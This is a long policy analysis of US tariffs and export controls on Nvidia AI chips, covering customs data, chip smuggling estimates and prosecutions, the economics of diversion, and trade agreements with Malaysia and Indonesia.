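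Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there, according to Fortune (2025), so US officials apparently wanted more detail than totals provide.

Customs data is still better than company accounts for tracing chips, because accounts can list sales by where the customer is billed rather than where the goods go. In its 2025 fiscal year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18% of its revenue but shipped less than 2% there, because many companies centralise their invoices in Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere.

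### Does a duty make importers less honest?

Economists have used the same two-sided comparison to measure how taxes change what importers declare. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, took 1,663 products that Hong Kong sold to China in 1998 and calculated an evasion gap for each:

evasion gap = log(exports that Hong Kong reported) − log(imports that China reported)

The gap was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of combined tariff and value-added tax that China charged on a product.

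Mislabelling accounted for much of this. Importers declared heavily taxed goods as similar goods with a lower rate, and there were some signs that they also understated unit prices, but they didn't seem to hide the total quantity. In 1996, for example, the tax on closely related kinds of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the evasion gap was 64% higher for the kinds with the highest tax. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, the difference in the gap shrank to about 3%.

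Hong Kong's exports of other countries' goods to China were more than five times as large as its exports of its own goods, and Chinese customs could not always tell the two apart. As a result, the study's data is noisy, and tax rates explain only a small part of the variation between products. Fisman and Wei argue that this confusion should not bias the result, because the same tax applied to both kinds of goods. They also compared how taxes and the gap changed from 1997 to 1998, which removes fixed differences between products, and found a slightly smaller effect.

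The 3% does not carry over directly to AI chips. Taken literally, it implies that a 25% tariff would make about half the value of the affected imports disappear from the declarations, but Fisman and Wei found little evasion at relatively low tax rates and a marked rise only above 34%. The main importers of AI servers are also large companies that depend on the US government's goodwill, which gives them a reason not to evade.

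The finding on mislabelling is more relevant, because the tariff under code 9903.79.01 is 25 percentage points higher than under the eight codes next to it. Under seven of those eight, an H200 server is exempt solely because of the use the importer declares. The temptation to mislabel is probably weakest for Nvidia's licensed sales to China, since BIS and a testing laboratory already know about those chips. It is stronger for a medium-sized American company whose data centre is below 100 megawatts and which might pass as a startup.

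Fisman, Wei and a co-author later studied goods that other economies sent to China through Hong Kong. This route had no legal tax advantage, but exporters used it more for products with higher Chinese tariffs. A high tariff may therefore push trade towards the hubs where officials find it hardest to track.

A duty improves the data in one way, by giving customs a reason to check it. A wrong code on a duty-free server loses the Treasury no revenue, so an auditor has little reason to look for it.

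### Could a tariff collect better information?

CBP has already used tariffs to make metal importers report more. Importers of many steel products must now name the country where the steel was first melted and poured, and importers of aluminium must say where it was smelted and cast. V. Alexander's *CBP Clarifies Section 232 Melt and Pour Requirements*, a customs broker's notice, adds that the steel rule applies even to goods exempt from the duty.

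Since June 2025, aluminium importers who can't identify the country have had to enter "UN", for unknown, and pay a 200% duty, according to AACB's *CBP Updates Section 232 Aluminum Reporting Guidance* (2025). Russian aluminium is charged the same rate. Deringer's *Metal Content Invoice Addendum* (2026), a form another broker gives its clients, still included the rule in April 2026 and tells importers to correct the entry once they learn the country.

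A similar rule for AI servers could require importers to report the chip model, the number of chips and their serial numbers, and impose a 25% tariff on any server for which they don't. Server makers already have this information, so reporting it would cost them little. Officials could then tell Blackwell servers from ordinary ones and trace a chip found in China to the company that imported it into the United States. But metal importers report where the metal came from, which stays the same after it arrives, while a chip can be moved after its importer reports it.

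The exemptions from the January tariff come closer to showing where chips end up, because importers who claim one declare what will happen to the chips. At first, little evidence supported these declarations. Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026), from another customs broker, told importers they would need written confirmation that a product was outside the performance bands or qualified for an exempt use. The proclamation in the Federal Register allows the Commerce Secretary to introduce end-use certificates by publishing a notice, without a new law or proclamation.

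White & Case point to an existing model in farm machinery, which can enter duty-free if the importer documents its actual use. Under the general rules for such goods, the importer declares the intended use on arrival and then has three years to prove that the goods were used that way. For H200s, the proof could be a certificate from the data centre listing their serial numbers. It would show that the chips were once installed there, but the owner could sell them a week later.

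Audits would have the same weakness. Importers generally have to keep their records for five years, but those records cover the import, and a company that has sold a server may not know where it is now. CBP also has limited time. It says it receives about 28.7 million filings a year under the entry-summary rules, and its cost estimate allows ten minutes to review each. To audit AI servers properly, CBP would first have to identify them, and it can't identify Blackwell servers from the current codes.

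### A deposit for proof of location

One customs procedure already works much like a deposit. A company can use a *temporary importation bond* to bring in goods for testing or repair without paying duty if it promises to export or destroy them, normally within a year. It backs the promise with a bond, usually for twice the duty. The duty on a $400,000 server with H200s would be $100,000, so the bond would be $200,000. The company would owe that $200,000 if it couldn't prove the server had left the country. Most companies pay an insurer to guarantee the money instead of handing over cash.

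Temporary bonds and drawback both reward proof that goods have left the country. A government worried about diversion would want to reward proof that they have stayed. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the importer of the $400,000 server pays a deposit of $100,000, registers the serial numbers of its eight chips and names the data centre where they will run. The government returns the money over five years as long as the owner keeps proving that the chips are there. It could return $20,000 a year or the whole sum at the end:

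| | $20,000 back each year | $100,000 back after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to an honest owner, if money costs 8% a year | about $20,000 | about $32,000 |
| Deposit still at risk after one year | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Deposit still at risk after four years | $20,000 | $100,000 |

Annual refunds are cheaper for the owner, at about 5% of the server's price, but after a few years the owner has little refund money left to forfeit.

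The deposit also has to be large compared with the profit from diversion. The Chinese university's October notice priced H200 cards at about $33,000 more than Nvidia had been charging. If a smuggler could earn that difference on all eight chips, they would gain $264,000, far more than the deposit. A deposit of $264,000, returned after five years, would cost an honest owner about $84,000, nearly as much as the 25% tariff. The government could avoid this cost by paying interest on the deposit.

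Even a small deposit would have some value, because the owner would have to prove where the chips were to claim each refund. Today, officials have to discover that a server is missing. With a deposit, a missed refund claim would alert them, and they could keep the money without winning a criminal case. The owner might prove the location through an inspection or, as *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests for data centres, with camera feeds that reveal tampering. Tracking built into the chip could eventually do the same. None of these methods would show who was using the chips over a network.

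The January tariff would be a poor basis for such a scheme because its performance bands leave out Blackwell chips. Hsiao puts US imports of processing units in the first half of 2026 at $143.2 billion. Extending the deposit to all those imports would tie up about $36 billion.

A deposit at the American border would also apply only to chips that cross it. These would include some of the chips that smugglers want. *5G CATS* reports that prosecutors allege several shipments to China through Malaysia and Singapore began in California. But nobody would pay a deposit on a server that went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. Honest companies would have a reason to put their chips abroad to avoid tying up money in deposits, and smugglers would have a reason to buy there.

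Malaysia could charge a deposit of its own. The United States could also require one as a condition of an export licence, which would cover chips that never enter the United States. That deposit would be part of the export controls rather than a tariff, and a company could argue that the deposit breaks the ban on charging for licences.

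## Do tariffs deter smuggling and resale to restricted buyers?

The January tariff does very little to deter smuggling. It doesn't apply to most chips headed for restricted buyers, meaning companies or states that may not receive them without a licence, and it doesn't change the penalties for smugglers who are caught. It could even help smugglers by raising the price of the lawful chips they compete with. Supporters of the licensed H200 sales argue that a Chinese company that can buy chips legally has less reason to buy smuggled ones. That may be true, but China has let in too few licensed chips to test it.

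### Which shipments pay the tariff?

In a typical diversion, a company in a country such as Malaysia or Thailand orders AI servers, claiming they are for its own use, and someone then sends them on to China without a licence. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which prosecutors allege much the same route, with shell companies and false paperwork.

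The tariff applies only where chips enter the United States:

| Leg of the route | January tariff | American export licence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to the United States | 25% on H200s without an exempt use, nothing on Blackwell chips | Not needed |
| United States to Southeast Asia | None | Needed for several countries since November 2026 |
| Taiwan directly to Southeast Asia | None | Needed for several countries since November 2026 |
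| Southeast Asia to China | None | Needed |

A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China never enters the United States, so the tariff doesn't apply. Smugglers who buy chips inside the United States may not pay it either. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. In a case like that, the supplier or an earlier seller would have imported the chips, perhaps under an exemption, without knowing of any plan to export them.

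Outlook Business reports that the tariff was partly meant to address transshipment, but this refers to licensed H200 sales, not smuggling.

The tariff may also make smuggling harder to investigate by pushing some trade out of the United States. A company that imports H200 boards, builds them into servers in California and exports the servers to Malaysia can't claim an exempt use or get the duty refunded. It can probably avoid the duty by assembling the servers in Taiwan instead. Honest companies and smugglers' suppliers both have this reason to move assembly abroad, and investigators would then have fewer American shipping records and witnesses.

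### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from indirect evidence. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). They used a probabilistic model, which combines uncertain evidence to produce a range of possible totals.

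CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among listings that gave a quantity, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400. From this, CNAS inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers may advertise the same chips, and some may advertise chips they don't have.

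Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and gives a higher figure, with a median estimate that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. It is also more than seven times the number of H200s that Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 would have bought.

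Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100 equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting, about the low end of its estimated range. The rest of the range allows for undiscovered smuggling. The low end is also somewhat uncertain, because courts haven't yet tested many of the allegations it includes.

The two estimates use different units. A Blackwell B200 has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so 660,000 H100 equivalents could be far fewer than 660,000 physical chips if many of the chips were Blackwells.

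Trade statistics give some indication of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. We would expect a gap in this direction if sellers hid the shipments and Chinese buyers declared them. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 50,000 to 85,000 chips. Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling, but the comparison also misses chips that travelled through other countries.

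All of these estimates end before the tariff began. They show how large the problem was in 2025, but can't show whether the tariff or the licensed H200 sales have changed it.

### The case over $2.5 billion of servers

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men over servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder and senior vice president of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Fortune (2026) names the manufacturer as Supermicro.

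Prosecutors allege that the men had executives at the Southeast Asian company order servers as if the company would use them itself. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States and sent to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan, then to Southeast Asia and finally to China. No one involved had a licence to send them to China.

The only amount that prosecutors specifically say went to China is at least $510 million, in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. At the server prices used above, that would be about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. The $2.5 billion that headlines often describe as smuggling is the value of everything the company bought in 2024 and 2025, which would be 40,000 to 67,000 chips at the same prices.

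According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, the diverted servers included H200s and B200s. If someone repeated the scheme today, the January tariff would apply to the H200s when they entered the United States for assembly, but not to the more powerful B200s.

The indictment also alleges that the defendants deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff and tried to mislead Commerce Department inspectors. If so, a warehouse visit is weaker evidence than it seems, at least when the owner has time to prepare.

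Each defendant faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break the export control law, and up to five years on each of two other charges. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. All three are presumed innocent. Supermicro said the indictment did not name the company or its chief executive, Charles Liang.

Other cases are smaller but follow a similar pattern. On 1 October federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026). If the charges are true, the chips may have been running in China for two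 years or more before the arrest.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out through data centres. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* relays reports that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia and that its largest customer is the Chinese company Alibaba. Investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed sent chips to China, which is different from renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer.

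According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce began investigating the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

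The "no sell" list may not have stopped deliveries. A Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, according to a New York Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship the chips.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion. Singapore's police opened a separate investigation that month.

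The American investigation was continuing in early December 2026. RedState's *Nvidia, Employees Subpoenaed in DOJ Probes Into Illegal AI Chip Exports* (2026) relays a CNN report that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia and some of its employees for information about Megaspeed and Supermicro. CNN's sources said Nvidia and the employees had cooperated, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said the subpoenas did not imply that Nvidia had done anything wrong. The sources also expected charges against people connected with Megaspeed, but the government had not yet announced any.

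### What does a smuggler stand to gain?

A smuggler compares the extra money a restricted buyer will pay with the chance and cost of getting caught. Ignoring shipping and other expenses, a simple version is:

expected profit per chip = (1 − p) × premium − p × loss

Smuggling pays as long as *p*, the chance of getting caught, is smaller than premium ÷ (premium + loss). The premium is the price in China minus the price the smuggler paid, and the loss is everything the smuggler forfeits if caught.

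Prices for smuggled chips are hard to find and compare. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. That averages about $30,000 each, although the purchases may have included different models. The university notice of October 2026 put an H200 card at about $60,000, compared with the roughly $27,000 Nvidia was charging Chinese customers.

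For newer chips, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* quotes a distributor who claimed to have sold ten racks of Nvidia's GB200 system for close to 40 million yuan (about $5.5 million) each. If these were standard 72-processor racks, that is around $76,000 per processor, including a share of the rack's other hardware. Nvidia doesn't publish a list price, so the premium is uncertain.

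The next table shows the chance of getting caught at which smuggling an H200 stops being worthwhile, assuming the smuggler paid $27,000 for the chip. In the third column, a smuggler who is caught loses the chip. In the last column, the smuggler also pays a fine of twice the Chinese price, because American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, or more for small transactions.

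| Price in China | Premium | Break-even chance, losing only the chip | Break-even chance, with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $3,000 | 10% | 3% |
| $60,000 | $33,000 | 55% | 18% |

At a price of $60,000, a smuggler who risked only the chips could lose half of them and still make money. The risk of prison makes the real loss larger, by an amount that is hard to estimate. But the table also assumes that the smuggler loses the chip. In the Supermicro case, the servers had allegedly reached China long before any arrests, and a smuggler who has already been paid by then may face prison but has not lost the stock.

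### Where the tariff enters the calculation

For a chip that never enters the United States, a tariff changes neither a smuggler's chance of getting caught nor the penalty. Its effect on the premium that buyers pay for smuggled chips depends on how easily Chinese companies can buy chips legally.

If any Chinese company could order as many licensed H200s as it wanted, a tariff passed on to buyers would make smuggling the chips profitable. Without a tariff, each chip would cost $27,000, and a smuggler who paid the same price elsewhere would make no profit. If Nvidia passed on the full 25% tariff, the lawful price would be $33,750, and the smuggler could earn up to $6,750 per chip by undercutting it. Cigarette smuggling works in much the same way when neighbouring places charge different taxes.

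In practice, the tariff probably added little to the smuggler's premium in 2026. Licences and Beijing's import limits kept lawful chips scarce, and that scarcity had already raised the premium a great deal. An H200 could sell for around $60,000 whether or not Nvidia had paid the tariff on its licensed chips.

If a smuggler's chips do pass through the United States, the supplier might charge the smuggler more to cover the tariff. That would cut the profit on an H200 by at most $6,750, from $33,000 to $26,250. If the chip sells for $60,000 in China and a smuggler who is caught pays the full fine, each extra percentage point in the chance of getting caught costs the smuggler $1,800 on average. Raising that chance by less than four percentage points would therefore reduce average profit as much as the whole tariff, and it would also affect Blackwell chips and routes that avoid the United States.

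Research on crime in general supports the same conclusion. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concludes that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of punishment. There is no obvious reason why a company executive who smuggles chips would worry less about getting caught than a burglar does, though chip smugglers may be unusual criminals.

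### Do legal sales draw buyers away from smugglers?

Allowing taxed, lawful sales probably deters smuggling more than the tariff itself does. A Chinese internet company that can buy an H200 from Nvidia for $33,750, with a warranty, technical support and no risk of an American investigation, has little reason to pay a smuggler $60,000. As buyers move to the lawful channel, the black-market price should fall, making smuggling less profitable.

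The tariff reduces this advantage by $6,750 a chip, but a large one remains. If the administration would not have allowed the sales without taking 25%, the tariff indirectly helps prevent whatever smuggling the sales prevent.

The H200 record so far gives this argument little support. Most of the H200s that Nvidia supplied were still waiting in Hong Kong in November, and the university's price in October was far above $33,750. Licensed sales had therefore probably not driven smugglers out of the market.

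Beijing's restrictions may even have helped smugglers, because a company that wants to buy H200s legally needs permission from both Washington and Beijing, while one that buys smuggled chips avoids asking either.

Beijing's release of the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be a better test of the argument. Together, they have almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. If the black-market price of an H200 stayed near $60,000 after such a release, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

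Even if the lawful channel were well supplied, some buyers would still use smugglers, and the buyers who worry US officials most are the least likely to switch. The licences don't cover Blackwell chips, which the distributors in the report on $1 billion of smuggled chips said were in high demand. A military laboratory that would fail BIS's checks can't use the lawful channel either, though it might buy fewer smuggled H200s if they became scarcer, or it might obtain licensed ones from a company that passed the checks.

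### Who is looking for smugglers?

The chance of getting caught depends heavily on BIS, which also polices many goods other than AI chips. Its budget for the 2024 fiscal year was about $191 million, less than the value of the servers in the Lui case alone. It has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2023 a single officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia. Foreign police and agents in the United States also help, as they did with Megaspeed, but few people are available to check thousands of servers.

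The government says enforcement has become much stronger. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations during Trump's current term, over chips allegedly worth billions of dollars. The statement also says that export control penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all kinds of goods, not just chips, and a few large settlements can account for much of an increase like that.

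The Entity List can work faster than criminal cases, which are slow because prosecutors have to prove them in court. BIS can add a company because of the risk it poses, without showing that it broke the law, and licences to supply it then become very hard to get. A smuggling network can set up a new company in response, but that takes time, and the new company has to win a supplier's trust.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 26 entities and three addresses, effective 8 October 2025. The bureau added no more until late November 2026. The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* carried a Reuters report that this was the longest gap in over a decade. In June, Reuters had reported that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

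Trade policy seems to be one reason for the gap. Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, but Lutnick and Kessler resisted, according to an Axios report described in Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. Lutnick reportedly warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the Treasury secretary had confronted Lutnick over the delay, but did not immediately comment on the other claims.

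Tariffs can weaken deterrence indirectly, because when the United States and China bargain over tariffs, they can make the enforcement of export controls part of the deal. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which made it harder for those firms to buy through a subsidiary. Two months later, as part of a trade truce with China that also lowered tariffs, BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and the suspension could be extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

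### What changed in November 2026

BIS closed the gap on 23 November by filing a rule that added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes, does not say that any took place. One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

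The listing came about two and a half years after Alibaba reportedly made its first major loan to Megaspeed, and 17 months after BIS agents visited the company. It also followed weeks of political pressure, after reports that American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China. Beijing rejects the allegation.

BIS left "Footnote 4" out of the listing, a designation that would have extended it to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, argues that the listing therefore does almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever they are made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

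BIS appears to have the stronger argument for the most powerful chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide, wherever they are produced. The missing footnote could still matter for weaker chips that the separate rule doesn't cover.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November, four days before the listing. Exporters now need an American licence to send high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. Previously, a reseller in Malaysia could often receive the chips without one. BIS can now examine the buyer before the first sale and refuse a licence before a smuggler gets the chips, but it still has to find out whether approved buyers keep them.

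## Can the threat of tariffs make other countries police chip exports?

Officials in Malaysia could inspect AI chips that American customs officers never see. The United States can seek their help by offering Malaysia lower tariffs on its other exports, such as furniture, or by threatening higher ones. In 2025 and 2026 this pressure helped secure written promises on export controls from Malaysia and Indonesia. There is far less evidence that the promises stopped any chips, and in November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for chips bound for both countries.

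### How the bargain works

Policing chip exports costs a country money, and it may also cost business if inspections delay trade or drive away data-centre customers. Most of the benefit goes to the United States. A government that cared only about its own trade would help if this sum came out positive:

gain from helping = (chance of higher tariffs if it refuses − chance if it helps) × loss from higher tariffs − cost of policing

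Malaysia had a lot to lose from a higher US tariff. *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), from Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI), projected a tariff of 24% or more without an agreement and 19% with one. Malaysia exported RM198.65 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, including RM56.2 billion of semiconductors, which the agreement exempted. The five-point difference on the remaining RM142 billion would come to RM7.1 billion a year, or about $1.7 billion at the exchange rate of late 2025. The true figure is lower because the agreement exempted many other products. The duty would hurt Malaysian exporters through lost sales and lower prices.

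The prospect of a large loss isn't enough to make a country police chip exports if it doubts the tariff will be imposed. A court may strike the tariff down, or American officials may hesitate to tax all of a country's goods over some missing servers. The threat is also useless if the tariff will rise whatever the country does. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that military threats likewise have to come with an assurance that compliance will avert the punishment.

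American officials also have to be able to tell whether the partner is helping. South Korea got a lower tariff in return for promising to invest $350 billion, and it confirmed its first project, a power plant in Texas, after Trump complained about the pace, according to *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026). Anyone can check whether a power plant exists, but if Malaysia reported that it had stopped no illegal chip shipments in a year, that could mean either that nobody tried to smuggle chips or that nobody looked for them.

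Even a government willing to police chip exports needs a law that covers the chips, and it needs customs officers who can recognise them. Malaysian customs officers struggle to tell AI servers from ordinary ones, just as American officers do.

### What the agreements say

Malaysia signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) on 26 October 2025. Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" them. Backfilling means selling a restricted buyer what American companies may not sell it. The article doesn't mention AI chips, but it covers the American controls on them because the United States imposed those controls on its own, not through an international agreement.

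The promise about the Entity List is weaker. Malaysia only has to cooperate "with a view to restricting" its citizens' dealings with listed companies.

Article 5.2 sets no deadline and requires no inspections or reports. The agreement is stricter about lost tariff revenue. Malaysia must "adopt and effectively enforce" measures against shipping goods through the country to avoid American duties, and must sign a separate agreement on duty evasion. The United States may also end the agreement and bring back the earlier tariff if Malaysia makes a trade deal with another country that endangers "essential U.S. interests". The penalty for neglecting export controls is less clear, because the United States may review the agreement and take whatever action its own law allows.

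Malaysia gets little assurance in return. Article 7.4 leaves the United States free to impose additional tariffs for national security and several other reasons. Under Article 5.2, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls, which could mean easier licences, but the article does not offer a tariff cut.

Both governments described the clause more mildly than its wording suggests. The Malaysian guide says that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation, subject to Malaysian law. The American fact sheet, USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, also refers to "cooperating on export controls". But "align with all" is hard to read as a promise merely to cooperate, though Malaysia can point to the article's words "through its domestic regulatory process".

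Indonesia's promise on export controls became firmer during the negotiations. Its July 2025 joint statement with the United States, also published by the American Presidency Project, mentioned only "cooperation on export controls". The agreement Indonesia signed in February 2026 requires it to "align with U.S. export controls", according to the text in World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026). The agreement's clause on evasion covers "duties and other measures", which might include export controls. Either side can leave with 30 days' notice, compared with 180 days in Malaysia's agreement.

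*Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, from Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat, quotes an official calling the agreement "purely related to trade" because the United States had dropped articles on nuclear reactors and the South China Sea. The agreement kept its export-control clause. Vietnam has also committed to align on export controls, but only in a framework for a later agreement, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Shifts In U.S. Trade In Asia* (2025).

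### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia took its main step on chips three months before it signed any agreement. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a statement of 14 July, announced that, with immediate effect, anyone exporting such chips or moving them through the country would need a permit. The rule relies on a catch-all provision in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or suspect that someone will misuse the goods or use them for a "restricted activity".

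The legal text appears to be much narrower than the announcement. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the Act defines a restricted activity as one that supports weapons of mass destruction, or dealing with people engaged in such an activity. On a plain reading, a reseller sending H200 servers to a Chinese company that wants to train a chatbot wouldn't have to notify anyone. The law firm added that the ministry might still demand notice in every case. The ministry said it was considering adding the chips to the control list, which would remove the doubt because listed goods need a permit anyway.

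An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to RM10 million. The maximum fine for a company is RM20 million, roughly the price of a dozen eight-chip servers, so the prison term would probably deter a large smuggling operation more than the fine.

The rule also doesn't apply to chips that stay in Malaysia. Oh Ei Sun, an analyst quoted by Bernama, the national news agency, said it would not affect local data centres because it concerns exports and transshipment.

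### Did tariffs cause it?

On 7 July 2025, a week before the rule, Trump told Malaysia that it would face a 25% tariff from August. This timing is consistent with the tariff threat having influenced the rule. The most direct evidence of a link is that Bernama's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal* lists the tighter chip controls among the security terms of the tariff negotiations.

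But Malaysia also faced a threat to its chip supply that same week. *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control* (Chee, 2025) notes that the rule followed reports that the United States might restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. American officials had also been asking Malaysia to monitor chip shipments since at least March. Malaysia's data-centre industry depends on those chips, so losing access to them could have hurt it more than a tariff on other goods.

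In its statement, the ministry said it acted to close "regulatory gaps" and help companies avoid "secondary sanctions". It didn't mention tariffs. A government is unlikely to want to admit that it gave in to a tariff threat, so the omission proves little, but the reference to sanctions suggests that officials were worried about American export law.

The threat to chip supplies therefore explains the permit rule at least as well as the tariff does. The evidence that tariffs were the cause is much stronger for the October agreement, which the ministry itself described as a response to unilateral American tariffs, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025).

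### What the Supreme Court ruling changed

The tariffs behind these agreements relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Trump had used it to announce a rate for one country and change it weeks later, without an investigation or a hearing. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had exceeded his authority. According to The Rakyat Post's *US Hits 15% Tariff* (2026), the Court reasoned that tariffs are a form of taxation, a power the Constitution gives to Congress.

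Trump immediately replaced them with a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days, or longer if Congress agrees. This was a poor tool for bargaining over chips. It applied to almost every country, so a country couldn't escape it by helping with export controls, and everyone knew when it would expire.

The Supreme Court ruling also left Malaysia better off without its trade agreement. Malaysian goods now faced a 10% tariff instead of the agreed 19%, as the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, pointed out in The Star's *ART deal not applicable after US Supreme Court overturns tariffs, says Johari* (2026). He later called the agreement "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). Malaysia had not ratified it, and many Malaysians had objected to its terms. The permit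 rule rests on Malaysian law, so it didn't depend on the agreement.

American officials, however, said in their trade agenda for 2026 that they expected to keep working with partners to implement the agreements, according to The Business Times' *US still expects governments to abide by reciprocal trade pacts* (2026). Stephen Olson, a trade specialist at a Singapore research institute, told the newspaper that Trump "will still have his tariff hammer" and would only need to use a different law.

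He was largely right. The administration used Section 301 for its forced-labour tariffs in July, and Malaysia got the lower rate of 10% because it had promised in the October agreement to ban imports made with forced labour, according to Malay Mail's *Trump’s new 10pc tariffs on Malaysia, what’s exempted and what comes next* (2026). The promise counted even though the agreement was unratified, but it dealt directly with the subject of the investigation.

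The tariffs proposed on 25 November are a bigger threat. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) reports that Malaysia's rate would be 18%, rising to 25% if USTR finds the current talks and Malaysia's existing commitments unsatisfactory. The extra seven points would cost up to RM10 billion a year on Malaysia's non-semiconductor exports, more than the gap it faced in 2025. According to News India Times (2026), an unnamed official told reporters that rates could be lower for countries that negotiate and higher for those that don't respond.

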